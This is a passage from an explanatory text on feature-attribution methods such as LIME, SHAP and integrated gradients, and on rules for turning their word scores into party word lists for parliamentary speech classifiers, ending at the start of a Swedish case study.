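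LIME scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, but they also depend on the length of the text. In the linear case that Mardaoui and Garreau analysed, a word's score is proportional to its TF-IDF value, and the software scales these values so that their squares add up to one in every text. If all the distinct words in a text have equal values, each value is 0.2 in a text with 25 distinct words and 0.05 in a text with 400. A word with the same weight in the model would therefore get a score four times as large in the shorter text. LIME also gives all copies of a word one joint score, while integrated gradients scores each occurrence separately.

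The baseline matters even for a linear model. Lundberg and Lee show that, if the words are independent, the SHAP score of a word in such a model is

φⱼ = wⱼ (xⱼ − E[xⱼ])

where E[xⱼ] is the word's average count. Suppose that "the" has a small positive weight and occurs 20 times in a speech, which is also its average. Measured against the average speech it scores zero. Measured against an empty text it scores 20 times its weight, and may beat every content word in the speech. Whether function words dominate an explanation can thus depend on the choice of baseline alone.

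LIME and the usual approximations of SHAP use random sampling, so a second run on the same speech gives somewhat different scores. Integrated gradients doesn't sample, so it gives the same scores every time if the settings and the classifier stay the same.

Some differences in a word's score between speeches are real, because the word's effect depends on its context. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) explained a neural network's judgement that "This is not bad" is positive, and LIME gave "bad" a positive score. That score fairly describes the word's effect in this sentence but is a poor guide to its effect in others. A rule for combining scores has to handle both these changes of meaning and the differences of scale.

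### What the scores cannot answer

Better sampling or a better baseline would not remove every difficulty. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on what anyone can infer from the scores of any method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. A method is *linear* if the scores it gives to the sum of two models equal the sums of the scores it gives to each model.

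The theorem also requires the class of models to be moderately rich, which roughly means that it must contain models that behave in opposite ways near the input but have the same scores. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

The questions concern what the model would do if the input changed. A rejected loan applicant, for example, wants to know whether raising a feature by some amount would raise the output. Someone looking for spurious cues wants to know whether the model ignores a feature in the neighbourhood of this input. Suppose somebody answers such a question yes or no by applying a rule to the scores. Always answering yes is right for every model where the answer is yes and wrong for every other model, so the success rates on the two groups add up to one. Tossing a coin gives the same total. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, in the worst case over the models in the class,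 no rule based on the scores does better. The scores therefore come with no guarantee, though they don't necessarily mislead on every model.

Completeness requires the feature scores to add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's output at the input x and at the baseline x′. If a model has only one feature, that feature's score must equal this difference, whatever the model does between the two points. Two models with the same outputs at x and x′ therefore give the same score, even if one's output is rising at x and the other's is falling. The score measures the total change from the baseline, not how the output would respond to a small change in the input.

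The theorem assumes inputs that can vary continuously, and the experiments used tables and images. It therefore doesn't apply directly to deleting words, which are either present or absent. But Shapley values have a similar gap in text. Here are three invented classifiers that all give "taxes" 0.6 and "cut" 0.4:

| Classifier | Empty text | "cut" | "taxes" | "cut taxes" | Effect of deleting "cut" from "cut taxes" |
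|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier example | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Words add independently | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Either word is enough | 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | +0.2 |

In the third classifier, removing "cut" makes the text look more like party A, even though the word has a positive score. The Shapley values are not enough to tell these classifiers apart. Measuring the joint effect of the two words would distinguish them but would make the explanation longer.

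The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because a word's single weight determines how any change in its count would affect z. Nor does it prevent gradients from correctly describing the effect of a very small change, though a tiny shift in a token's vector doesn't correspond to any edit a speaker could make. LIME is also exempt because its scores are not complete, but that doesn't make it reliable, since it is sensitive to bandwidth and sampling. The most useful way around the theorem is to edit the speech and rerun the classifier, for example by deleting "cut" to see whether the label stays the same.

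### Disagreement between methods and between classifiers

The methods define a word's absence differently, so they often rank the same words differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, traces such disagreements to hidden mathematical choices, such as the baseline, the path and the procedure for generating altered inputs. Two methods that disagree may both be correct because they measure slightly different things.

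In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) compared the 20 highest-scoring tokens from five explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and two based on gradients. DeBERTa-v3, a more recent relative of BERT, sorted medical abstracts into five categories, with 1,000 abstracts per category, without any training on the task. The methods agreed well in clearly defined categories, where the classifier was usually right, and much less where it was uncertain. Party classifiers are wrong about a fifth or more of Swedish speeches, so many speeches probably fall into the uncertain group. Even when methods agree, their scores may not be faithful to the classifier, because methods that damage the text in the same way can share the same error.

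Scores from a single method also change when the classifier is retrained, even if its accuracy doesn't. Zafar and colleagues trained pairs of text classifiers that differed only in the random starting values of their final layers. For texts that both classifiers in a pair labeled the same way, they compared the top-scoring quarter of the tokens from each, dividing the number of tokens on both lists by the number on either. The average over four datasets and four transformers was 0.56 for integrated gradients and 0.65 for SHAP. For integrated gradients, this means that the two lists shared roughly 72% of their tokens, compared with about 25% by chance. More than a quarter of the tokens ranked most important therefore changed even though the predicted label did not.

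That study dates from 2021, and newer work on audio found lower agreement. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) trained an audio model nine times on each of several tasks, such as identifying speakers and recognising spoken commands, with at least 99% accuracy every time. Yet pairs of models usually shared fewer than 60% of their top-scoring short slices of sound. Adding up or averaging the scores within longer units, including whole words, didn't raise agreement. Computing the scores by altering whole words did, but only for commands, which depend on a few specific words. Speaker identity can show anywhere in a recording, so each model may rely on different clues.

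Transcripts contain far less redundant detail than sound, so these figures don't apply directly to them. The explanation might still apply, because a speaker's party, like their identity, leaves many small traces throughout a speech. It may still be worth scoring whole words from the start instead of scoring pieces of words and merging them afterwards.

Part of this instability is unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" here means that it orders every pair of features. To see why, suppose that one classifier relies more on "labour" and an equally good one relies more on "market". A faithful ranking must put a different word first for each classifier, while a stable ranking must be the same for both. Researchers can avoid the conflict by giving up one of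 the demands, for instance by averaging over repeated training runs and allowing ties between words that the average can't separate.

### Using scores to find candidate cues

Despite these problems, word scores identify the words that affect a classifier's label much better than random selection does. Zafar and colleagues removed tokens from film reviews in order of importance until BERT changed its label. On average, this took 58% of the tokens in random order, 39% in the order given by integrated gradients, and only 10% in SHAP's order. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) also found that SHAP did consistently well on text classification, followed by gradient methods. However, the scores in Zafar and colleagues' study also beat random order when the classifier's final layers were untrained, so success on such a test is not enough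 to show that the scores reflect what the classifier learned about the classes.

The case for using scores as a search tool goes back to the original LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen. LIME showed that the classifier's prediction for one post relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from the format of the messages. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The scores did not need to be exact, because they only had to draw attention to the suspicious words, and a simple count then confirmed the problem.

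Party researchers can likewise use scores to choose words to test. If "opposite" ranks high in speeches that the classifier assigns to one party, they can delete or replace it in every test speech that contains it and count how many labels change. They can then repeat the edit with words of similar frequency for comparison. It is sensible to choose candidates using at least two methods that treat a word's absence differently, because each may miss words that the other finds. The fit of LIME's linear model and the total of the integrated gradients are worth checking before interpreting the words. Anyone publishing a list of words also needs to report which output the scores explain, what replaced the missing words, how many samples or steps the software used, and how it merged pieces into words.

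## Combining word scores into a list for the class

Scoring many speeches produces a table W with one row per speech and one column per word. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the score of word j in speech i, and most entries are zero because most words don't appear in most speeches. An aggregation turns each column into one number. To make a party's word list, the researcher usually keeps only the rows for speeches that the classifier assigned to that party, applies the aggregation and sorts the words by the result.

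The rule for combining scores can determine which word ranks first. Suppose the classifier assigned 1,000 speeches to party A. "The" occurs in all of them and scores 0.01 in each. A party slogan scores 0.20 in each of 40 speeches, and the name of a village scores 0.60 in the only speech that mentions it. A political scientist would probably expect the slogan to rank first, because it has a sizeable effect in a fair number of speeches. Two of the most common rules give different results. Adding up each word's scores ranks "the" first, with a total of 10 against 8 for the slogan, while averaging them over the speeches that contain the word ranks the village name first.

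### Adding up the scores

Ribeiro and colleagues published a rule for text together with LIME:

Iⱼ = √( Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ| )

The aim is to rank words highly if they help to explain many different texts. In the example, the absolute scores add up to 10 for "the", 8 for the slogan and 0.6 for the village. The square roots are 3.16, 2.83 and 0.77, so "the" comes first.

Taking the root doesn't change the ranking of the words, but it matters for the formula's original purpose, which was to choose texts for a person to read. The procedure, SP-LIME (for "submodular pick"), assumes that the person will read only a few explanations. It picks texts one at a time, each time choosing the one whose explanation adds the most importance from words not covered by earlier picks. The total importance covered is always at least 63% of the best possible. Because the procedure adds up the importance of different words,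 the root gives rare words more weight relative to common ones. Four village names like the one in the example would together outweigh the slogan, whereas without the root it would take 14.

Simulated users identified the better of two classifiers more often when shown texts picked this way than when shown randomly picked texts, especially when they saw only a few. This supports the method of choosing texts, but, as van der Linden and colleagues point out, it doesn't show whether the formula ranks words well.

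LIME's limit on the number of words per explanation, ten in the simulated tests, can also change the ranking. "The" would seldom be among a speech's ten strongest words, so it would drop down the list however the scores are combined. The limit also removes words with small, steady effects that may add up to a lot.

The SHAP software uses a formula that looks different but often gives the same ranking. SHAP's *bar plot*, a page of its documentation, defines a feature's importance as the mean absolute score over all N samples:

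Iⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ |φᵢⱼ|

where φᵢⱼ is the SHAP score. N is the same for every word, so dividing by it leaves the order unchanged, and "the" again beats the slogan, by 0.010 to 0.008. The documentation applies the formula to census data, in which every person has an age and a level of education. In text, somebody has to decide whether a speech without the word counts as a zero. SHAP's *Emotion classification multiclass example*, a tutorial for text, averages word scores without specifying this. If the missing words count as zeros, "the" comes first, and if the software leaves them out, the village does.

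Van der Linden and colleagues identify two assumptions behind the square-root rule, and both also apply to SHAP's average. The first is that a higher score means a larger effect, even when the scores come from different texts. This is doubtful because scores differ in scale between speeches. The second is that more frequent words matter more, which tends to push function words up the list.

However, a high rank for "the" may be correct. If the word really adds 0.01 to the output for every speech, it changes the output more in total than the slogan does. A list meant to show where the classifier's output comes from should then include it.

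### Averaging over the speeches that contain a word

Van der Linden and colleagues' first alternative divides the sum by nⱼ, the number of texts in which the word has a score other than zero:

Iⱼ = Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ| / nⱼ

This removes the advantage of frequent words, but it assumes that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs. It also puts the village first, with 0.60 against 0.20 for the slogan and 0.01 for "the". A single score is a poor estimate of a word's usual effect, and a large collection of speeches contains thousands of words that occur once. Some of these will score high by chance and fill the top of the list.

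The simplest remedy is a minimum number of speeches. Requiring five removes the village and puts the slogan first. But a word in four speeches then vanishes, while a word in five can still lead the list. A more gradual remedy is to add a constant to the denominator, such as 10:

Iⱼ = Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ| / (nⱼ + 10)

This is the same as pretending that every word also occurred in ten more speeches and scored zero in each. Ten extra zeros hardly affect a word with 1,000 real scores but reduce a word with a single score to an eleventh of its average. The slogan now scores 0.16, the village 0.055 and "the" 0.0099. In this example, the slogan stays first for any constant between 3 and 3,000. Words in real data are less clearly separated, so it helps to try several constants and note which words' places in the list depend on the choice.

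| Rule | "the" | Slogan | Village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of summed absolute scores (SP-LIME) | **3.16** | 2.83 | 0.77 |
| Mean absolute score, with absent words as zeros (SHAP) | **0.010** | 0.008 | 0.0006 |
| Average over speeches containing the word | 0.01 | 0.20 | **0.60** |
| The same with 10 added to the number of speeches | 0.0099 | **0.16** | 0.055 |
| Square root of summed squares | 0.32 | **1.26** | 0.60 |

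The last rule in the table comes from a misreading. *NormLime* (Ahern, Noack and colleagues, 2019) describes LIME's formula as the root of the summed squares, but the LIME paper sums absolute values. Squaring makes a score of 0.20 count 400 times as much as a score of 0.01, instead of 20 times as much. The slogan therefore ranks first under only one of the two formulas, so a paper that reports using "LIME's global importance" needs to print the formula.

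Ahern and colleagues' own rule addresses the problem that scores from different texts are not on one scale. It multiplies each score by its share of all the absolute scores in the same text and then averages:

Sⱼ = (1/nⱼ) Σᵢ ( |Wᵢⱼ| / Σₖ |Wᵢₖ| ) × |Wᵢⱼ|

For a class, the rule averages only over the inputs that the model assigned to that class. In a test on images of handwritten digits, people chose which of four pictures best highlighted the pixels that set a digit apart. The rule received 939 of 1,660 votes, and the squared version of LIME's formula came second with 438. The vote measures plausibility, since people judged how the pictures looked. In a separate test, the pixels ranked least important were deleted and the model was retrained. The rule did as well as any other with up to half of the pixels deleted, but SHAP and LIME did better beyond 60%. Neither result is much evidence of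 how the rule would perform on speeches, because every image has the same pixels while most words are rare. Because the rule divides by nⱼ, it has the same problem with one-off words as the plain average.

### Comparing a word's scores across parties

A word can have high scores in the speeches of every party and so distinguish none of them. Van der Linden and colleagues' second alternative lowers the rank of such words. It starts by computing how a word's importance is divided among the classes:

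pⱼ(c) = √( Σ_{i in c} |Wᵢⱼ| ) / Σ_{c′} √( Σ_{i in c′} |Wᵢⱼ| )

where "i in c" means the texts that the classifier assigned to class c. The next step is to compute the entropy of these shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

Hⱼ = −Σ_c pⱼ(c) log pⱼ(c)

Entropy is zero if all of the importance falls in one class and highest if every class has an equal share. The class score is the square-root score multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1:

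Iⱼ(c) = [ 1 − (Hⱼ − H_min) / (H_max − H_min) ] × √( Σ_{i in c} |Wᵢⱼ| )

H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropy of any word. Words that occur once always have an entropy of zero, so without the multiplication by the square-root score they would all tie for first place.

Suppose the classifier in the example also assigned 1,000 speeches to party B. "The" scores 0.01 in each of these too, so it has the highest possible entropy, a weight of zero and a final score of zero. The village occurs only in a speech assigned to party A, so it keeps its score of 0.77. Suppose also that two speakers from party B quote party A's slogan mockingly, with an absolute score of 0.20 each. The slogan's weight falls to 0.31 and its final score to 0.89, which is still the highest. If a third speaker quotes it, the slogan's score drops to 0.70 and the village ranks first.

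Three quotations against 40 uses seem too few to make up 21% of the importance. They account for only 7% of the summed scores, but the square root raises their share. This is a real drawback for parliamentary speech, because parties constantly quote each other's slogans. Using plain sums in the shares would reduce it.

The weight also depends on the number of parties. If two left-wing parties share a word equally, it gets a weight of zero in a two-party classifier. With eight parties, it keeps two thirds of its score, provided that the entropies of the other words cover the full range. This is reasonable because the word separates those two parties from the other six. But the word with the highest entropy always gets a weight of zero, even if the classifier relies on it heavily.

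### Counting how often a word fixes the label

In *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) give each word in a text a yes-or-no score: it either is or isn't an *anchor*. A word is an anchor if the classifier nearly always gives the text the same label when that word is kept and a language model replaces other words at random. For each class, they count how often each word was an anchor, A⁺, and how often it occurred without being one, A⁻.

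Some anchors are false alarms, and common words collect more of these because they occur more often. Mor and colleagues therefore assume that a fraction α of the anchors are genuine and that the rest are ordinary words drawn at their usual frequencies. If a is a word's share of all anchors, b its share of all non-anchors and q its share of the genuine anchors, then a = αq + (1 − α)b. Solving for q gives their rule:

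q = a/α − (1/α − 1) b

They set α to 0.5, which makes it q = 2a − b.

Here is an invented case with 1,000 anchors and 400,000 other words:

| Word | Anchor | Not an anchor | √A⁺ | A⁺ / (A⁺ + A⁻) | 2a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 40 | 20,000 | **6.3** | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| Slogan | 30 | 10 | 5.5 | 0.75 | **0.06** |
| Village | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | **1.00** | 0.002 |

"The" makes up 4% of the anchors and 5% of the other words, so the rule subtracts much of its score. The slogan loses nothing because it is almost absent from the other words. The village also keeps its whole share of the anchors, which is tiny.

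The rule assumes that words are independent of one another and that false alarms occur in proportion to a word's ordinary frequency. The second assumption may not hold if the replacement procedure treats some kinds of words differently. The value of α is also a guess that is not checked against the data.

Mor and colleagues' lists show the same pattern as the invented case. For Amazon toy reviews that were not spam, the average per occurrence gave "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths". The square-root rule gave "not", "but", "it" and "the" among its first words, and their own rule gave "not", "but", "disappointment" and "broke". For positive tweets about the coronavirus, "corona" ranked in the top 20 under the square-root rule but about 750th under theirs.

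### Testing the rules by deletion

If a list ranks words by their influence on the classifier, deleting the top words should change its output a lot. Van der Linden and colleagues turned this idea into a test they call AOPC-global, for "area over the perturbation curve". They rank all words once, using the whole collection. In each text they then delete the highest-ranked word that it contains, then the next, and so on up to K words, and record how far the probability of the original label falls:

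AOPC = 1/(K + 1) × average over texts of Σₖ₌₀ᴷ [ f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ]

Here f(x) is the probability for the whole text and f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) is the probability after k deletions. If deleting one, two and three words lowers a probability of 0.90 to 0.70, 0.60 and 0.60, the drops are 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, and the score is their average, 0.20. A higher score indicates a better ranking, and drops that grow quickly over the first few deletions indicate that the highest-ranked words matter most.

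A 2019 study compared three rules on two neural networks of types that predate the transformer. One network classified 3,000 sentences from film, product and restaurant reviews as positive or negative, with 85% accuracy. The other sorted about 20,000 newsgroup posts into 20 topics, with 75% accuracy. LIME's square-root rule did only slightly better than deleting words at random, and no better over the first few deletions. The other two rules did clearly better than LIME's. Of these two, the average per occurrence was slightly ahead on the reviews, and the entropy-weighted score was ahead on the newsgroups.

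They suggest that the number of classes explains this difference. A word such as "goalie" may have a large effect in posts about hockey and almost none in posts about the other 19 topics, so averaging over all the posts hides its importance. With two classes, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so averaging hides much less. A list for one party avoids part of this problem because it averages only over speeches assigned to that party.

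Mor and colleagues repeated the comparison with two transformers, BERT and DeBERTa, and with logistic regression, and got different results. The models classified tweets by sentiment and Amazon reviews as spam or genuine. The average per occurrence did worst, while the square-root rule and the entropy-weighted score did about as well as their own method.

The two studies deleted different words, which probably explains much of the contradiction. Van der Linden and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked words in each text. A village name at the top of the ranking does little harm in that test, because the 999 speeches without it lose their own highest-ranked words instead. Mor and colleagues deleted only the first 20 words of the list, so texts that contained none of them did not change. If each of those words occurs in only one text, the deletion affects about 20 texts. The second test is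 closer to what a political scientist publishes, which is a short list meant to describe a whole party, and the plain average is a poor choice by that standard.

The scores also differed. LIME gives a small score to almost any word, while a word counts as an anchor only if it passes a threshold. This difference may be why the square-root rule looked so much better in the later study.

The deletion test doesn't show that Mor and colleagues' rule is better than the square root. They argue that it is more useful because its lists contain fewer insignificant words, but that is a judgement of plausibility. They also removed stop words from the candidates to speed up computation, which can make a list less faithful.

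The researchers tested eight of their top words directly by writing a short sentence around each one and adding it to every text with the opposite label. Adding "It is just a small item" to spam reviews of toys lowered the classifier's accuracy by 60%, compared with 8% when "usual" replaced "small". Across the eight sentences, accuracy fell by between 32% and 62% with the listed word, and never by more than 8% when the word was replaced or left out. This is good evidence that those words affect the classifier, but it covers only eight words that the researchers picked.

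Computing time is an obstacle for all these rules because each needs scores for thousands of texts. Mor and colleagues needed almost two days to run the published anchor software on 10,000 documents. Better code reduced this to just over an hour, and shortcuts then made it up to 30 times faster, bringing the time down to minutes. One shortcut stops scoring words that can no longer reach the top 20. Another lowers the certainty required for each anchor, because errors in single texts tend to even out over a collection, and this often improved the list. The fast and slow versions shared about 80% of their top words.

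These figures apply to texts of at most 200 characters. Mor and colleagues excluded longer texts because single words have less influence in them, so they produce fewer anchors and less meaningful results. Parliamentary speeches are far longer, so the method would probably have to work on sentences or short passages.

### Signed and absolute scores

Rules based on absolute values measure how much a word changes the output, regardless of direction. A word that regularly lowers the probability of party A can therefore appear on party A's list. For example, if party A's members often say "solidarity" but the word raises the classifier's probability for party B, it would rank high on both lists, and readers would take it as typical of both parties.

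Averaging the signed scores avoids this, but a word with opposite effects in different speeches can end up near zero. A simple compromise is to add up the positive and negative scores separately and publish both totals. A word with totals of +8 and −7 then looks different from one with +1 and 0, although both have a signed total of 1.

Noise also affects signed totals less than absolute totals. LIME's random sampling gives even an irrelevant word a small score, positive in some speeches and negative in others. If these scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.0125, their absolute values average about 0.01. Over 1,000 speeches the absolute scores add up to about 10, enough to put "the" ahead of the slogan. The signed scores mostly cancel and typically total about 0.4, positive or negative. Comparing the two totals therefore helps distinguish a function word with a small, steady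 effect from one whose scores are only noise.

The unit of the scores affects a signed average too. In an example from SHAP's tutorial on emotions, the main word in the sentence is "humiliated". In probabilities, the word scores +0.86 for sadness and only −0.40 for joy, because the probability of joy starts at 0.22 and cannot fall below zero. In log odds, the scale of the number z that the classifier converts into a probability, the scores are +6.9 and −6.7. According to the tutorial, adding and subtracting effects is more natural on this scale. For a class list, log odds also keep speeches with a probability near 0 or 1 from contributing artificially small scores, but a few speeches with extreme values of z can then dominate the average.

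### Which speeches to include

A researcher can average word scores over all speeches the classifier assigned to a party, all speeches the party's members gave, or only the party's speeches that the classifier assigned correctly. Van der Linden et al. and Ahern et al. both use the predicted class. This fits the aim of describing the classifier, because wrong predictions also show what it relies on.

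Keeping only correct predictions makes a list look more like the party, since it leaves out speeches by other people. But it also hides misleading cues, such as "immigration" in the Austrian speeches, because the mistakes are the best evidence of them. Comparing a list made from the correct predictions with one made from the errors is more informative than either list alone. Words prominent only among the errors are the ones that mislead the classifier.

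The restriction may leave almost nothing to average for small parties. The Austrian classifier recognised so few speeches by PILZ, and wrongly assigned it so many by other parties, that neither a restricted nor an unrestricted list would be informative. No method of combining the scores can fix this, so it is sensible to report no list for PILZ.

Members who speak often cause another problem. Ribeiro and colleagues noticed it in their newsgroup data, where the classifier used the names of frequent posters. Suppose party A has 50 members in parliament. One of them gave 500 speeches and used the word "peatland" in all of them, with a score of 0.10 each time. The other 49 gave ten speeches each and never used the word. All 50 members used the party slogan in a fifth of their speeches, also with a score of 0.10 each time.

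Averaged over all 990 speeches, with absent words as zeros, "peatland" scores 0.051 and the slogan 0.020. One member's favourite subject has become the party's most typical word. The alternative is to average first within each member's speeches and then across members:

Iⱼ = (1/M) Σₘ [ (1/Nₘ) Σ_{i by m} Wᵢⱼ ]

where M is the number of members and Nₘ is the number of speeches by member m. Now "peatland" scores 0.10 for one member and zero for the other 49, which averages to 0.002, and the slogan keeps its 0.020.

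This gives a member with one speech as much weight as a member with 500, so an unusual speech by a member who rarely speaks can distort the list. It helps to require a minimum number of speeches per member, and to list a word only if several members use it. A minimum number of speakers also filters out village names better than a minimum number of speeches, because a local representative may mention the village a hundred times.

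Averaging by speaker changes only the description, not the classifier. A classifier trained on all 990 speeches may still have learned that "peatland" indicates party A, and would apply this to anyone who used the word. Limiting the speeches per person before training, as Çöltekin and colleagues did, addresses this problem in the training data. The two averages describe what influences the classifier in a typical speech and for a typical member, respectively.

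### When the average describes no member

A party average may not describe any of the party's members. Suppose half of them represent rural districts and half represent cities. "Farm" scores 0.20 in the rural members' speeches, "rent" scores 0.20 in the urban members' speeches, and neither word occurs in the other group's speeches. Both words average 0.10 and appear side by side at the top of the list. No member talks about both farms and rents, but a reader could easily picture a typical member who does. Drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for a group is called the *ecological fallacy*.

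Okeson, Caruana and colleagues raise this objection to the mean absolute score in *Summarize with Caution* (2022). In 2020 they interviewed ten machine-learning developers who use tools such as SHAP. All ten relied on rankings by mean absolute score somewhere in their work, and some complained that the average overlooks features that are rare but influential when present.

The researchers then showed seven of the ten a model and its usual ranking, followed by three more rankings of the same scores:

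- The *range* is the difference between a feature's highest and lowest score, which draws attention to extreme cases.
- The *typical range* runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile and so ignores the most extreme cases.
- The *frequency in the top three* is the share of cases in which the feature is among the three with the largest absolute scores.

One model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Capital gains had the third-highest mean absolute score, 0.73, but were among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked had a lower mean, 0.43, but were in the top three for 34%. A few people with very large capital gains raised the mean for that feature.

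After seeing all four rankings, the developers were less sure that they understood the model, as the researchers had hoped. Most looked for features whose rank differed between the lists and started debugging from those. Some worried about the time this would take. The study had seven participants, who all saw the usual ranking first, so it is better evidence of how people might use several rankings than of how much they benefit.

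Some of these measures don't work for text. The slogan in the earlier example is missing from 96% of the speeches, so its 5th percentile, 95th percentile and typical range are all zero. The same is true of any word that occurs in fewer than 5% of speeches, unless the researcher leaves out the speeches without it. The frequency in the top three is more useful, perhaps extended to the top ten for long speeches. It depends only on how the words rank by score within each speech, so differences between speeches in length and in the classifier's confidence don't affect it.

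A more thorough solution is to divide the speeches into groups and make a separate list, known as a cohort explanation, for each. SHAP's software can do this for groups that the user defines, or it can find groups with a decision tree. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) illustrate the idea in *CohEx* with an invented model that predicts a disease from a patient's age and family history. Age is the more important feature on average, but this average fits none of the groups well. Both features matter for young patients with many affected relatives, only age matters for middle-aged patients and for young ones with few affected relatives, and neither matters much for older patients.

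Meng and colleagues argue that averaging the existing scores within each group isn't enough. LIME and SHAP score a case by comparing it with altered versions of it or with other cases, and many of these lie outside the group. Their method starts with random groups and recomputes every score using only members of the same group. It then regroups the cases by their features and new scores, and repeats both steps until the groups stop improving.

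The effect of recomputing is easy to see in a linear model, where a SHAP score is the word's weight times the difference between its count and its average count. If a budget speech contains "taxes" three times, the average speech contains it 0.5 times and the average budget speech contains it three times, the word scores 2.5 times its weight compared with all speeches but zero compared with other budget speeches. The first score partly reflects the subject of the debate. Someone studying party differences will often want the second, which measures what the word indicates about party once the subject is known.

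Meng and colleagues tested their method on the invented patients, hourly bicycle rentals and images of digits. A group's explanation should stay the same if the model changes only for cases outside the group. On the bicycle data, recomputing the scores reduced the error on this measure from 3.19 to 0.50. On the patient data, adding the entropy weighting of van der Linden and colleagues to an older grouping method raised the error from 0.03 to 0.10, because those weights depend on the whole collection.

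The groups were unstable. The method scored between 0.33 and 0.44 on an index where 1 means two runs produced identical groups and 0 means they agreed no more than chance. A simpler method based on decision trees scored 0.47 on the patient dataset and 1.00 on the other two. None of the tests used text, where thousands of rare words would probably make stable groups even harder to find. For parliamentary speech, it is therefore safer for the researcher to define the groups in advance, for example by subject of debate, role in parliament or period.

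There is some evidence from text that predefined groups help. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues*, trained a classifier to tell whether a person or a language model had written a customer's messages in hotel and travel conversations. They divided the messages by *dialogue act*, meaning what a passage does, such as stating the number of travellers, then made a word list for each act and compared these lists with a single list for the whole collection.

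They combined the scores using Mor and colleagues' rule and, separately, the log-odds ratio with a prior, a method from political science for comparing word frequencies. The prior pulls rare words towards their overall frequency, so a single occurrence counts for little. Under both rules, on both datasets and for both classes, deleting words on the separate lists lowered the classifier's probability more than deleting words on the single list. All the differences were statistically significant.

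Part of this advantage probably arises because a list made for statements about hotels contains more of the words that occur in them, so there is more to delete. This is still a benefit, because a list whose words rarely occur in a speech explains little about it. Yuan and colleagues suggest that longer texts could be grouped by topic instead. In parliament, this would mean one list for each party and subject, such as the Social Democrats on health or the Moderates on taxation. However, each list would be based on fewer speeches and speakers, so one-off words and talkative members would have more influence on it.

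## Party studies in Sweden, Finland and Austria

Research teams in Sweden, Finland and Austria have each fine-tuned a BERT model on parliamentary speeches and looked for the words that influenced its predictions. The Swedish team published ranked word lists for two parties, and the Finnish team read highlighted speeches from eight parties by hand. The Austrian team tried two scoring methods on a nine-party classifier and found nothing in the scores that would help a political scientist.

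### Sweden: one set of words, two rankings

Saynova and colleagues used debates from 1993 to 2018 to train a classifier to distinguish Social Democrats from Moderates. After cleaning and balancing, they had 108,169 speeches for training, 12,019 for testing and 2,000 for producing explanations. They do not mention keeping each member's speeches out of both the training and test sets at once, so the classifier may have partly relied on the speaking habits of members it had seen in training.

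Logistic regression on single words reached an accuracy of 76.9%. Pairs of words did worse (73.2%) and sequences of three worse still (69.4%), while adding both to the single words made no difference. BERT reached 78.4%, but its F1 score was 76.7, slightly below logistic regression's 76.8. The linear model's weights already included content words such as "sick", "unemployed" and "the employment line" (a Moderate catchphrase), alongside "also" and "in particular".

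The two annotators classified 58 and 56 of their 100 speeches correctly. Their agreement was 0.4 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both used the two labels about equally often, they gave the same answer for about 70 speeches and were both wrong on about 28 of those. Two people guessing independently with the same accuracy would both be wrong on only about 18. The annotators apparently shared some ideas about how the parties talk, and those ideas often misled them.

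Saynova and colleagues built the word lists for BERT in four steps:

1. Score the words of each speech with LIME and keep the ten strongest.
2. Divide these words by the sign of their scores into one list per party. A word with positive scores in some speeches and negative scores in others goes on both lists.
3. Drop words that occur in only one or two speeches and sort the rest, either by a normalised LIME score or by how specialised the word is.
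4. Print the text around each top word, so that a reader can see how speakers used it.

The procedure is meant to skip misclassified speeches, but according to the results section, LIME was run on all 2,000. The first two steps produced 2,043 words for the Moderates and 2,085 for the Social Democrats. Dropping the rarest words left 1,456 and 1,334. These lists are still far too long to read, so what a reader sees depends largely on how the words are sorted.

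The normalised score is

hⱼ = (1/mⱼ) Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ

where Wᵢⱼ is the LIME score of word j in speech i and mⱼ is the number of times the word occurs in the 2,000 speeches. This differs from averaging over the speeches in which the word has a score, because mⱼ also counts the occurrences that never made a speech's top ten. Suppose "of" occurs 10,000 times and is among the ten strongest words in 300 speeches, with a score of 0.02 each time. Its total is 6 and its normalised score is 0.0006. A slogan that occurs 12 times and scores 0.06 in each of eight speeches gets 0.04, which is 67 times as much, although its typical score is only three times as large. Function words therefore end up at the bottom largely because of the rule, and their position doesn't show that the classifier ignores them.

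The second way of sorting uses *word embeddings*, vectors learned from general text that place words with similar uses close together. Each word has only one vector, unlike in BERT. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the vectors for the words on a party's list differ most, and a word's position along that direction becomes its sorting score. Saynova and colleagues found that political terms gathered at one end and general words at the other, probably because political terms appear in distinctive contexts. The classifier supplies the candidate words but does not affect their ranking. The top-ranked word is therefore the most specialised on the list, but may have had little effect on the predictions.

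The lists began and ended as follows, in English translation:

| List | Sorted by normalised LIME score | Sorted by PCA |
|---|---|---|
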